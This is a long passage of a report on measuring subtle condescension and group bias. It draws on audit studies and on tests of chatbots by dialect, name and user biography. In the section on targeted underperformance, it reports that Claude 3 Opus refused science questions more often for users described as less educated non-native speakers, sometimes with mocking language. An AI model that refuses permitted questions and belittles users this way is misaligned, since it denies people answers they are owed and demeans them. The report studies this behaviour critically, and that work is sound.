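In 2024, De Wynter and colleagues tested language models on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts and outputs in 28 languages. The models were acceptably accurate overall but had difficulty with microaggressions and other subtle harms that depend on context.

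Newer models probably recognise more. *Jagged Judges* tested nine of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on difficult statements from ToxiGen, but it measured the stability of their verdicts, not accuracy. As the previous section described, few verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question, but many changed in response to arguments. Verdicts on toxicity were still among the more stable. The models changed their verdicts more often when judging whether a person or a machine had written a text.

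Arguing with a judge mostly made it less accurate. In cases with a known correct answer, when a judge changed its verdict after scripted objections, it went from right to wrong 56% to 63% of the time. When another language model did the persuading, the figure was 70%. A company that let its chatbot appeal against a verdict of condescension could therefore expect the appeals to overturn more correct verdicts than mistaken ones.

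Disagreement among the nine models before anyone argued with them was the best predictor of an unstable verdict. This suggests a simple precaution: ask several models and send the cases they disagree on to a person. The result also fits what one would expect of deniable remarks, since some models will accept a believable innocent reading at once and others can be talked into it. But ToxiGen's statements concern named groups, so the test doesn't show how easily a model could be argued out of its verdict on a remark that names no group, such as one about a receipt.

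### What the words leave out

Some classifier errors occur because the text lacks the information needed to judge it. Wang and Potts point out that the same sentence can be friendly between friends and condescending from a customer to a shop assistant. Condescension depends on the speaker assuming a higher status that the listener doesn't accept, and the words may not reveal either person's status.

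Giving a classifier the earlier part of the comment as well as the quoted passage helped slightly. On a test with 20 ordinary passages for every condescending one, F1 (averaged over the two categories) rose from 0.65 to 0.68. Context may matter more than this small gain suggests, because the classifier still had no information about who the two people were, what they thought of each other or how people normally talked in that forum.

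Background knowledge can matter as much as the conversation. The Implicit Hate Corpus includes the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans." It came from a hate group that was objecting to staff who aren't white, but without that background it looks like a complaint about foreign workers. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, a 2025 paper, uses language models to supply such background.

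A chatbot's developer has the whole conversation, which most moderators don't. A judge that reads it can check whether "Let me put that more simply for you" came after the user said "I'm lost" or after the user corrected the chatbot's arithmetic. Context can confirm an innocent explanation or rule it out, so a remark that is deniable in isolation may no longer be deniable once the judge has read the conversation.

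### Whose judgement should a classifier learn?

Even with all the context, people disagree. The two main raters of the news paragraphs gave different labels to 1,457 of them, more than the 995 that ended up in the patronising class. Leaving out the paragraphs that either rater had called borderline raised agreement (kappa) from 0.41 to 0.61. But much deniable condescension is borderline, so leaving it out makes the task easier by removing many of the cases that matter here.

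With enough raters, random disagreement would cancel out, but disagreement between social groups would remain. Breitfeller and colleagues hoped to use differences between women's and men's ratings to find sexist microaggressions, on the theory that women find them more offensive than men do. On average, this was true of the known microaggressions, compared with open insults. They then trained one classifier to find Reddit posts with a large gap between women's and men's ratings, and another to find posts that were offensive in general. The two did about equally well, with six and seven microaggressions among the posts that the researchers finally checked. One reason may be that men were more offended than women by many of the known microaggressions, and the first classifier would have discarded such remarks.

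A label that averages everyone's ratings hides differences between groups. Suppose women rate a remark 5 out of 7 for offensiveness and men rate it 1. With equal numbers of each, the average is 3, the same as for a remark that everyone finds slightly rude. A developer could train the classifier to predict each group's rating separately, but would still have to decide which rating should trigger a flag.

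Gunturi and colleagues openly chose to let the judgement of Black participants decide the label when annotators who weren't Black disagreed about a post. This seems reasonable for racist remarks about Black people, since those participants knew more about how such remarks are used. Another team could choose a different panel and get a classifier that flags different posts, and both teams could report high accuracy against their own labels. High accuracy means that a classifier agrees with its raters, who may have missed the slight themselves.

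### The price of catching more

Lowering the threshold can catch more slights, but it would have achieved little with Perspective in Han and Tsvetkov's test, because the harmless posts had the same average score as the veiled offences. Han and Tsvetkov had selected both sets that way, but deniable remarks naturally resemble harmless text. A better classifier would still make some mistakes, and how much they matter depends on how rare condescension is.

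Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies and 1% of them are condescending. A classifier catches 80% of the condescending replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

- It flags 0.80 × 100 = 80 condescending replies.
- It also flags 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 harmless ones.
- So 80 of its 575 flags are right, or about 14%.

These error rates are not pessimistic, since Han and Tsvetkov's classifier did slightly worse even with every training label correct. A less sensitive classifier can be more useful when slights are rare. If 1% of posts were veiled offences, the version of their classifier that recognised 51.1% of them and passed 87.6% of harmless posts would be right in only about 4% of its flags. The version that recognised 37.5% would be right in about 14%, because it raised far fewer false alarms.

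Flags are right much more often if condescension is more common. If it made up 3% of replies, a third of the flags in the first example would be right. Nobody knows the normal rate, and Wang and Potts chose their ratio of 20 to 1 from informal observation. Breitfeller and colleagues found six sexist microaggressions in 200 random posts from forums on subjects such as relationships and gender. They then used classifiers to select 2,000 promising posts, had crowd workers rate them, and found 13 in the best 120 candidates. This problem tends not to show in published scores, because about half of ToxiGen is toxic and about 40% of the Implicit Hate Corpus is hateful.

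Whether 14% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. It is excellent for a developer who wants examples of condescension to study, since a reviewer would find 14 times as many per hour as by reading replies at random. If the software deletes every flagged reply, it will delete six harmless ones for each condescending one. Unless someone also reads the reply, a flag is close to worthless as proof that a particular user was belittled.

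### False alarms on African American English

False alarms affect some groups more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias began with the raters, who often mistook features of the dialect for rudeness. Raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in.

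Developers have also used toxicity classifiers to detoxify what language models write, for example by training the models further on text that a classifier rates as harmless. Xu and colleagues examined several detoxification methods in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). The detoxified models became worse at handling text in general, but especially text in African American English and text that mentioned minorities. Because the classifiers associated the dialect with toxicity, the methods suppressed harmless uses of it along with abuse.

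The models in that study are old, but the mechanism matters for selective incivility. A user who writes in African American English and gets a clumsy or irrelevant answer is treated worse than other users. The answer may contain nothing toxic, so the toxicity score can improve even when these users get worse answers than before.

False alarms could also make a chatbot seem to treat two groups differently when it doesn't. Suppose a chatbot adopts some features of each user's dialect, and 1% of its replies are condescending whoever is asking. The classifier from the earlier example catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies in standard English and 10% of those with features of African American English. It will flag 5.75% of replies to users of standard English and 10.7% of replies to users of African American English. An engineer might conclude that the chatbot is nearly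 twice as condescending to Black users, even though the whole difference comes from the classifier's false alarms. To rule this out, somebody has to check a sample of replies by hand and measure the false alarm rate for each group.

### A perfect reader

Suppose all these problems were solved, so that a reader sees the entire conversation, knows the user and the local customs, and never misjudges whether a remark is condescending. This reader would recognise that the belittling reply about the train fare was condescending to the woman who received it, who had asked a clear and polite question.

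Suppose a woman receives a reply that contains a slight but no slur, and it could have come from either of two chatbots. One makes such remarks in 10% of its replies to everybody. The other makes them in 10% of its replies to women and 2% of its replies to men. If the reader starts out thinking the two equally likely, the probability that the reply came from the biased chatbot is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10), or 50%, the same as before. The woman would get the same words equally often from both, so no amount of skill in reading them could help tell the chatbots apart.

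The reader might still suspect sexism, because women often hear remarks like this one, but that suspicion rests on what other people have said to other women. Even Martin's single interruption of Amina counted as weak evidence only because the calculation assumed we already knew how often biased and unbiased chairs interrupt women. To tell the two chatbots apart, the reader would have to see what they say to men who ask about the same train fare.

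## What does comparing groups show that a single remark cannot?

To compare how a chatbot treats women and men, a tester keeps the situation the same, changes the person's apparent gender, and counts how often the slight occurs for each group.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are women, and 3% of its replies to women are condescending, compared with 1% of its replies to men (invented figures). Its developer allows at most 5% of replies to be condescending. The overall rate is (3% + 1%) / 2 = 2%, so the chatbot meets the limit. It would still do so if the rate for women rose to 9%. A small group has even less protection. If only one user in 20 belonged to the badly treated group, 81% of replies to that group could be condescending, and 1% of replies to everyone else, without the overall rate exceeding 5%.

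### How many replies does a comparison need?

A tester who asks about the train fare 50 times as a woman and 50 times as a man can expect one or two condescending replies as a woman and one or none as a man. Chance could easily produce such a difference, or hide a real one. The number of replies needed per group, n, depends on the rate for women, p₁, and the rate for men, p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

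The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, which means that if the chatbot treated both groups alike, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. In our example:

n = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0099) / 0.0004 ≈ 764

A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 768, so the tester needs about 770 replies per group. The tester would need many more to detect a smaller gap, such as about 3,800 per group to tell 3% from 2%.

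These numbers hold only if whoever labels the replies never makes a mistake. The classifier from the previous section's example catches 80% of condescending replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so it would flag 7.25% of the replies to women and 5.75% of those to men. The tester could still detect that difference, but would need about 4,200 replies per group, over five times as many as with perfect labels.

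### How many of the slights are excess?

If the chatbot sends 1,000 replies to women, 30 are condescending. At the men's rate there would have been 10, so 20 are excess:

excess share = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁ = (3% − 1%) / 3% = 2/3

This calculation assumes that nothing else about the women's conversations makes condescension more likely, and that being a woman never prevents a slight. If only the second assumption is false, two thirds is a minimum. Suppose the chatbot sometimes talks down to men, but not women, about childcare, and that 4 of the 10 slights these women would have received as men are of that kind. Then only 6 of their 30 slights would have happened anyway, and the other 24 happened because the user was a woman.

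The estimate is also rough. If a test with 770 replies per group found rates of 3% and 1%, the true excess share could plausibly be from about 25% to 85%.

As with the surplus interruptions in the manager's meetings, nobody can tell which 20 of the 30 slights are excess. A woman who received one can say only that there is a two-in-three chance that a man would have got a polite reply.

### The same applicant in two caps

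A tester can easily keep the situation the same for a chatbot by sending an identical question in two separate conversations, signed "Maria" in one and "John" in the other. This is a matched pair, two inputs alike in everything but a signal of the person's group. But a shop manager would notice if the same person came back under another name, so Hebl, Foster and colleagues (2002), in *Formal and Interpersonal Discrimination*, sent each applicant to several shops and chose at random which group the applicant would seem to belong to.

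Sixteen students in Texas each applied for jobs at up to six shops, wearing a baseball cap that read either "Gay and Proud" or "Texan and Proud". They put the caps on without looking, so they didn't know which one they had. They followed a script and carried hidden tape recorders. The researchers discarded seven visits in which an applicant saw the cap in a mirror or glass door, leaving 84. The students wore both caps, so differences in their charm should largely cancel out. The caps were assigned to shops at random, so friendly managers were as likely to see one as the other.

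| Outcome | "Gay and Proud" | "Texan and Proud" |
|---|---|---|
| Employer said jobs were available | 43% | 56% |
| Employer let the applicant fill in a form | 60% | 71% |
| Employer called back | 12% | 19% |
| Employer let the applicant use the toilet | 51% | 56% |
| Length of conversation | 4 min 5 s | 6 min 23 s |
| Words spoken | 169 | 257 |
| Employer's negativity, rated by the applicant (1 to 9) | 3.84 | 2.94 |
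| Employer's negativity, rated from the recording (1 to 9) | 4.40 | 4.01 |

A manager who ends a conversation after four minutes can say that a customer was waiting. That is a good explanation for one short conversation, but customers had no reason to turn up more often when the cap said "Gay". The differences in conversation length, words and the applicants' own ratings were all statistically significant. The applicants didn't know which cap they had on, so they couldn't have been looking for bias in particular shops.

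The ratings from the recordings are weaker evidence. The article reports that difference as significant too, but the averages and standard deviations it gives are quite compatible with chance, and in its table of correlations the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is 25%.

Hebl and colleagues conclude that employers avoided formal discrimination, such as refusing an application, but not interpersonal discrimination. The evidence that they avoided formal discrimination is thin, because the study was too small to rule it out. All four formal outcomes were worse for applicants in the "Gay and Proud" cap, though none of the differences was significant. By the formula above, detecting a difference between 12% and 19% takes about 420 visits per cap, ten times as many as the students made.

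The cap is also an unusual way to reveal one's sexuality. Some managers may have disliked the public statement more than the fact that the applicant was gay. The researchers considered "Straight and Proud" as a comparison but thought it would bring the Ku Klux Klan to mind.

### Nineteen thousand emails

Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, used random assignment on a much larger scale. In spring 2015 they emailed 19,079 American public offices, including libraries, school districts and sheriffs, to ask a simple question, such as when the office was open or what documents a parent needed to enrol a child. About half the emails, chosen at random, came from distinctively white names ("Jake Mueller" or "Greg Walsh"), and the rest from distinctively Black names ("DeShawn Jackson" or "Tyrone Washington").

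The offices answered 71.7% of the emails with white names and 68.0% of those with Black names. The researchers counted a reply as cordial if it addressed the sender by name or contained a word such as "Hi", "Dear" or "Thank". Of the replies to white names, 73.5% were cordial, compared with 67.9% of the replies to Black names. Replies to the two groups were equally long and arrived equally fast.

Leaving "Hi" out of a reply is a slight that is very easy to deny. Across thousands of replies, 32.1% of those to Black names lacked a courtesy, compared with 26.5% of those to white names, a gap far too large to be chance. The excess is (32.1 − 26.5) / 32.1, or about 17% of the replies to Black names that lacked one, so most of the omissions had nothing to do with race. A Black sender who attributed one curt reply to race would probably be wrong, even though the offices as a whole clearly treated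 Black senders worse.

The keyword measure is crude. It counts a brusque answer as cordial if it ends with "Thank you" and may miss a warm one that begins "Sure, happy to help!" These errors probably affect both groups about equally, and if so, they make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

A more serious problem is that the researchers could compare tone only among offices that replied. Although the emails went out at random, officials chose whether to reply, so the offices that answered Black senders may differ from those that answered white senders. Suppose some hostile officials ignore Black senders and send white senders a curt answer. Their curt answers lower the average tone of replies to white senders, but their silence towards Black senders isn't counted, so the comparison understates the bias. If those officials are instead polite to white senders, the comparison overstates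 the bias in tone.

*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) demonstrates the problem on a similar study of Latino names. Among replies alone, those to Latino names were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly, a gap that could have been due to chance. When Coppock counted every missing reply as "not friendly", the gap was 6.1 points and statistically significant. The same remedy works on the figures from Giulietti and colleagues. Of all emails sent with white names, 0.717 × 0.735 = 52.7% got a cordial reply, against 0.680 × 0.679 = 46.2% of those sent with Black names. This comparison is fair, but it no longer distinguishes rude replies from missing ones.

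Chatbot testers face the same problem if a model refuses women more often than men, because comparing the tone of the remaining answers could then mislead them.

Names can also suggest social class, so officials might have been avoiding people they took to be poor. To check, the researchers sent a second round of emails in which every sender was an estate agent, and the gaps hardly changed. But *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry in exposure* points to a flaw in such checks. Officials see the sender's name before they open an email but the occupation only afterwards, so the occupation can't influence whether they open it. This weakens the check on reply rates more than the check on courtesy, because officials who replied had presumably opened the email, though they may still have overlooked the occupation in the signature.

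### When nobody can assign the group

Often the only evidence is a record of past interactions. A developer can count condescending replies in a chatbot's logs, but women and men may have asked different questions or phrased them differently. Suppose the chatbot gives condescending replies to 5% of hesitant questions ("Sorry, I think I might need a form?") and to no others. If 60% of women's questions and 20% of men's are hesitant, women get condescending replies 3% of the time and men 1%, as in our example, even though the chatbot's replies don't depend on the user's sex.

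Statistical adjustment compares like with like. Sort the questions into kinds, find the gap between women and men within each kind, and average the gaps:

adjusted gap = Σₖ wₖ(p₁ₖ − p₂ₖ)

Here wₖ is the share of all questions that are of kind k, and p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are the rates for women and men within that kind. Hesitant questions make up 40% of the total, so the adjusted gap is 0.4 × (5% − 5%) + 0.6 × (0% − 0%) = 0. The method can adjust only for differences that someone has recorded.

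Researchers cannot randomly assign a driver's race, so Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017) used a more elaborate form of adjustment in *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*. They analysed 981 traffic stops made by 245 officers in Oakland, California, in April 2014. Of these stops, 682 involved Black drivers and 299 involved white drivers.

Seventy people rated 414 of the officers' utterances from transcripts. They could see what the driver had just said but weren't told the driver's race. On a four-point scale, they rated remarks to Black drivers 0.23 points less respectful on average. The researchers then used these ratings to build a statistical model that could score all 36,738 utterances. Apologies, thanks, formal titles and phrases such as "drive safe" raise an utterance's score, while stumbling speech, "my man" and orders to keep hands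 on the wheel lower it. The model's scores agreed with the average human rating about as well as individual raters did.

The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the officer's race, whether there was a search, and whether the stop ended in a warning, citation or arrest. Officers were still less respectful to Black drivers, but only by 0.05 on a standardised scale, which is too small to notice in one remark. The difference is clearer at the extremes. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear an utterance from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth. If race were the only difference between the stops, 38% (0.61 / 1.61) of the least respectful remarks to Black drivers would be in excess of the rate for white drivers.

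Among the ninety officers who had stopped drivers of both races, the differences in how they spoke to the two groups formed roughly a bell curve. A few hostile officers therefore can't explain the gap, and much of it could come from officers who each seem almost even-handed.

A harder objection is that drivers who expect hostility may be curt first. The researchers accept that this may explain some of the gap, but they also found a gap in the first 5% of each stop, before most drivers had said much. The seriousness of the offence did not explain the gap in the 869 stops for which they had ratings.

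Adjustment can also remove too much. If officers search Black drivers more readily because of their race, and speak less respectfully during searches, then adjusting for searches hides part of race's effect on respect.

City Journal's *Conjuring Disrespect*, a hostile review, points out that students rated only 1.1% of the utterances. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size, so the percentage itself isn't a problem. But 414 utterances is a small sample for learning all the ways an officer can be disrespectful. The model also explains only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings and can't account for tone of voice.

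The same kind of footage can show whether behaviour changes. The University of Michigan (2024) reports a later study in Oakland in which officers spoke to drivers more respectfully after training in fair procedures. But if respect increases equally for all drivers, the gap between groups stays the same.

### Should the comparison hold phrasing fixed?

In the example of hesitant questions, the gap between women and men disappeared after adjustment. Whether the chatbot passes the test depends on what the tester wants to know. It treats women and men the same when they write the same way, so matched pairs signed "Maria" and "John" would show no difference. But women still receive three times as many condescending replies, which is selective incivility under the definition based on rates. A developer could reduce this disparity by training the chatbot not to talk down to hesitant people.

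Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested whether language models penalise this kind of phrasing. They took 100 job interview questions and paired a confident answer to each with a hedged one, which had the same content but added phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". Seven models scored the answers on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, or about 20% less. (The abstract says 25.6%, which is roughly how much higher the confident score is than the hedged one.)

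The models' explanations suggest that they treated a confident style as evidence of better content. Explanations from Llama 70B, the least fair of the seven, included praise for clarity in 8 of the 11 confident interviews and none of the 11 hedged ones. The researchers had checked that the content was the same, so a hedged answer gave no sign that the candidate knew less. This weakens the objection that an employer may reasonably prefer candidates who sound sure of their facts.

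This result is strong evidence of a penalty for hedging but weak evidence of a penalty for women. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. Suppose the hedged answers contained 40 more hedges per 1,000 words than the confident ones (an invented figure), and each hedge lowered the score equally. The 1.8-hedge gap would then lower women's average score relative to men's by only 0.666 × 1.8 / 40, or 0.03 points. Measuring the actual disparity would require scoring answers that women and men really gave.

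### When the measure is biased

A fair comparison between groups depends on how the behaviour is scored. If officers say "my man" more often to Black drivers than to white drivers, and both officer and driver take it as friendly, a model that counts it as disrespect will exaggerate the disparity. Voigt and colleagues tested part of this objection by measuring formality separately, and found that officers were equally formal with both groups.

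A language model used as a judge can itself be biased. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave three models 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. On average, they rated the African American English versions less polite, less articulate and ruder. Such a judge could create the same false disparity between users as the classifier that raised more false alarms on African American English.

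The gap generally grew when a model was given both tweets at once. For DeepSeek-V3, effect sizes were on average 52% larger than when it rated the tweets separately. Some other versions of Meta's Llama model didn't show the increase consistently. The gap may have grown because a judge who sees two versions together looks for a difference between them, and here the only difference was dialect.

This matters for tests that show a judge two replies together, as Anthropic's test of political even-handedness does. Side-by-side grading can reveal small differences in helpfulness that separate grading would miss, but it may also amplify the judge's prejudices. A tester could grade both ways and be cautious about any gap that appears only side by side. For a system that ranks job applicants against each other, however, the side-by-side result is more realistic.

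The effect sizes in this study aren't directly comparable with those for incivility at work. Kondapally and colleagues divide the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences, not of the individual scores. If r is the correlation between the two scores in a pair, and both sets of scores are equally spread out, then:

paired d = d / √(2(1 − r))

The two measures are equal at r = 0.5. At r = 0.875 the paired measure is twice as large, so a "medium" 0.6 would be 0.3 on the usual measure.

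Averages can also hide differences that go in opposite directions. If a judge rates half the African American English tweets one point too high and half one point too low, d is 0. The researchers therefore also report the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction. They treat any value above zero as a sign of bias, which is too strict because random variation in a model's ratings would also produce a value above zero. A better baseline would be how much the ratings differ when the model scores the same tweet twice.

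### Many comparisons

A tester who compares enough groups will probably find a disparity even if the chatbot treats everybody alike. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of comparisons. In the sample size formula, this replaces 1.96 with 3.02, so detecting the gap between 3% and 1% takes about 1,460 replies per group instead of 770. Choosing the comparisons before seeing the data also helps.

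Chance can't explain the dialect results. When the three models rated the tweets separately and without dialect labels, 35 of the 36 comparisons were significant, whereas about two would be expected by chance. But with 2,019 pairs, any paired d above about 0.04 is significant, so a significant difference may still be too small to matter.

Dividing the data too finely can produce the opposite mistake. Job centres received 731 of the emails to public offices and replied slightly more often to Black names than to white ones. The margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so this doesn't show that job centres are fairer. They could easily have the same gap as other offices.

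### What counts as a signal of the group?

Even a well-designed comparison can give a different result if the tester signals the group differently. Public offices answered 69.1% of the emails from DeShawn Jackson and 66.9% of those from Tyrone Washington. Giulietti and colleagues suggest that the surnames may explain the difference, since about 42% of Americans called Jackson were white in the 2000 census, compared with 5% of those called Washington. If some officials thought DeShawn Jackson was white, the study underestimates discrimination against people they know to be Black.

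Stating the group openly doesn't have a consistent effect either. When Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialects, the gap grew for two of the three models when the tweets were presented side by side, but shrank for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when the tweets were rated separately. A model may respond more cautiously when a label makes it obvious that the test is about race, much as the students in the hiring experiment avoided discriminating when their discrimination would have been obvious. A tester who finds no gap between "Maria" and "John" should therefore also try a mention of a husband, a dialect and an explicit statement of the group, because users reveal who they are in all these ways.

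## Do language models treat some users with less respect?

A language model can be disrespectful to the person it is talking to without saying or deciding disrespectful things about people, and vice versa. A chatbot might explain the travel form to everyone in the same friendly way but advise an employer against hiring applicants who write in African American English. It might also assess every applicant fairly but talk down to applicants who ask it for help. Only rudeness to users corresponds to selective incivility at work, but a model's judgements about people may help explain that rudeness.

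### What native speakers thought of the replies

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how GPT-3.5 replies to informal messages that people had written about everyday matters in ten varieties of English. The varieties were standard American English, standard British English and eight with less prestige: African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. Native speakers of each variety rated the replies to messages in that variety from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including condescension, warmth and respect.

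On average, replies to the less prestigious varieties rated 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping and 15% worse for condescension. Replies to all eight varieties seemed more condescending than replies to standard English.

These percentages compare average ratings, so they don't mean that a quarter of the replies were demeaning. If replies to standard English averaged 1.6 for demeaning content (an invented figure), a rating 25% worse would be 2.0, and both are near the bottom of the scale. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same replies would average 0.6 and 1.0, a difference of 67%. The effect size d would be the same on either scale, so it is a better measure.

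However, raters scored replies to the less prestigious varieties about 10% higher for respect. The researchers suggest that people may hear standard English as respectful, and GPT-3.5 wrote almost entirely in it. Its replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of standard American messages but only 3% of those of African American English. A reply can be both formally respectful and condescending, so a test that measured only respect would have made GPT-3.5 appear to favour speakers of the less prestigious varieties.

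The comparison has two weaknesses. Each group rated replies to its own variety, so differences in how groups use the rating scale may explain some of the gap. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), a study of chatbots for people with post-traumatic stress, non-white participants rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies 3.81 for empathy on average and white participants 3.53. That difference could be due to chance, but a similar difference would matter here because each variety had only about 14 raters on average. The messages also came from different sources. The Kenyan and Indian ones were from private letters, the standard English ones from Reddit and the Singaporean ones from text messages. A chatbot may sound more patronising when it answers a personal letter, whoever wrote it.

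The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate the style of each message. The gap in stereotyping between standard English and other varieties was smaller with GPT-4, but only because stereotyping had increased more in its replies to standard English. Its stereotyping ratings were 39% higher than GPT-3.5's for standard English and 14% higher for the other varieties, so a developer who tracked only the gap would have mistaken this for progress.

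### The same question from different people

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked language models the same 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, but varied a short biography of the user placed before each question. Some biographies described a highly educated native English speaker, and others described someone with little schooling, poor English or both.

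Claude 3 Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the questions when the biography described the user as a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and a small Llama 3 model hardly ever refused. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The figure was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models.

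The 43.74% is a share of refusals, not of all replies. If it also held for the group that Claude refused most often, about 4.8% of all replies to that group (0.11 × 0.44) were condescending refusals, which is still a large disparity.

Some of these refusals were openly disrespectful. One began "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!" In another, Claude said that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village" and that it didn't want to mislead the user. Taken alone, the second refusal could be honest caution, but Claude gave other users the correct answer, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain it.

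The researchers acknowledge that the biographies they used were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect. People also rarely describe their village before asking a science question. However, chatbots now store facts about their users, so a model may well receive something like a biography along with a question. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models with user profiles in memory, but it measured how well they understood emotions, not how politely they answered.

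In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a much weaker signal, the user's first name. They took real requests to ChatGPT and generated replies as if the user had a typically female or male name, or a name common in a particular racial group. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, as it would if the chatbot advised Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.

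Chatbots answer with some randomness, so the researchers subtracted the pairs that went against the stereotype:

net rate = (share of pairs that fit the stereotype) − (share of pairs that reverse it)

Suppose a chatbot suggests a teaching project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering. In another quarter, the reverse will happen, so the net rate is zero. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels out these chance differences, which addresses the excuse that any one reply was luck.

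On a random sample of requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for all six models. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 was asked to write a story. The figures for race are less reliable because GPT-4o's judgements agreed less with people's. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names.

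GPT-4o was also a poor judge when it was told who had received each reply. It classed almost any difference between the replies as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the labels showing who had received which. Hiding the labels solved this problem. Anyone who uses a model to look for disrespect should probably hide them too.

This measure would miss most group-neutral slights, such as adding "as the staff handbook explains" when replying to a woman, because they don't match any well-known stereotype. But GPT-4o also rated GPT-4o mini's replies on nine general qualities, including tone and politeness, and the ratings didn't differ significantly by gender or race. That is good evidence that a name alone had little effect on how politely GPT-4o mini answered.

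In a finer comparison, however, GPT-4o judged the reply to the female name to be simpler in 52.1% of pairs. Simple language isn't rude, and people often disagreed with GPT-4o about which reply was simpler. But a comparison of 100,000 requests can detect a difference this slight, which no individual user could notice.

The low rates for names are compatible with the high rates for biographies, because a name like "Melissa" carries very little information about the user, whereas the biographies practically encouraged a low opinion of them. Eloundou and colleagues also point out that swapping names can't detect bias related to how people write or what they ask about. ChatGPT had the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time, but it has the user's writing in every chat.

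### When people write about different things

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) studied replies to Reddit posts asking for mental health support. GPT-4 inferred each poster's race from the text, then wrote a reply, and separate classifiers scored the reply for empathy. Replies to posters GPT-4 labeled as Black scored 2% to 13% lower than replies to posters whose race it couldn't infer.

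These people wrote different posts, so their problems may have differed too. To check, the researchers took 11 posts that gave no sign of the writer's race and added one, either openly ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or through a detail such as wearing natural hair. GPT-4's average empathy score was 0.50 for the Black versions and 0.51 for the white ones. The gap nearly disappeared, but 11 posts are too few to rule out a small one.

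GPT-4 may therefore have been responding to what people wrote about, not to their race. If so, the disparity wouldn't show that it treats identical requests differently. But a Black user could still get a colder answer because of the way she describes her depression, and the disparity still counts under the definition based on rates.

Human volunteers on Reddit showed a similar gap, with average empathy of 0.447 towards posters who seemed Black and 0.503 towards those who seemed white. In the matched test, people's replies varied more with race and sex than GPT-4's did. A clinic that judged GPT-4 only against perfectly equal treatment could therefore reject it for an alternative that treats people less equally.

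### Judging people by how they write

The models in all these tests are now old. Tests of newer models have focused on what they infer about people, often using a method from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and standard American English, some of them in pairs with the same meaning. Without mentioning race, they then measured which words each model predicted in a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be…".

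The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty", but when asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose only positive words, such as "brilliant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English.

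The formula for excess slights gives (27.7 − 22.8) / 27.7, so about 18% of the death sentences for speakers of African American English were excess. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

Developers seem to have removed the prejudice they knew about. The web contains both open racism and a good deal of mockery of Black speech. Filters and human raters remove much of the open racism, but hardly anyone had trained models to treat two dialects alike. GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback, described African Americans more favourably than GPT-3 did, but its associations with African American English were no better. This pattern resembles modern discrimination by people who sincerely reject prejudice.

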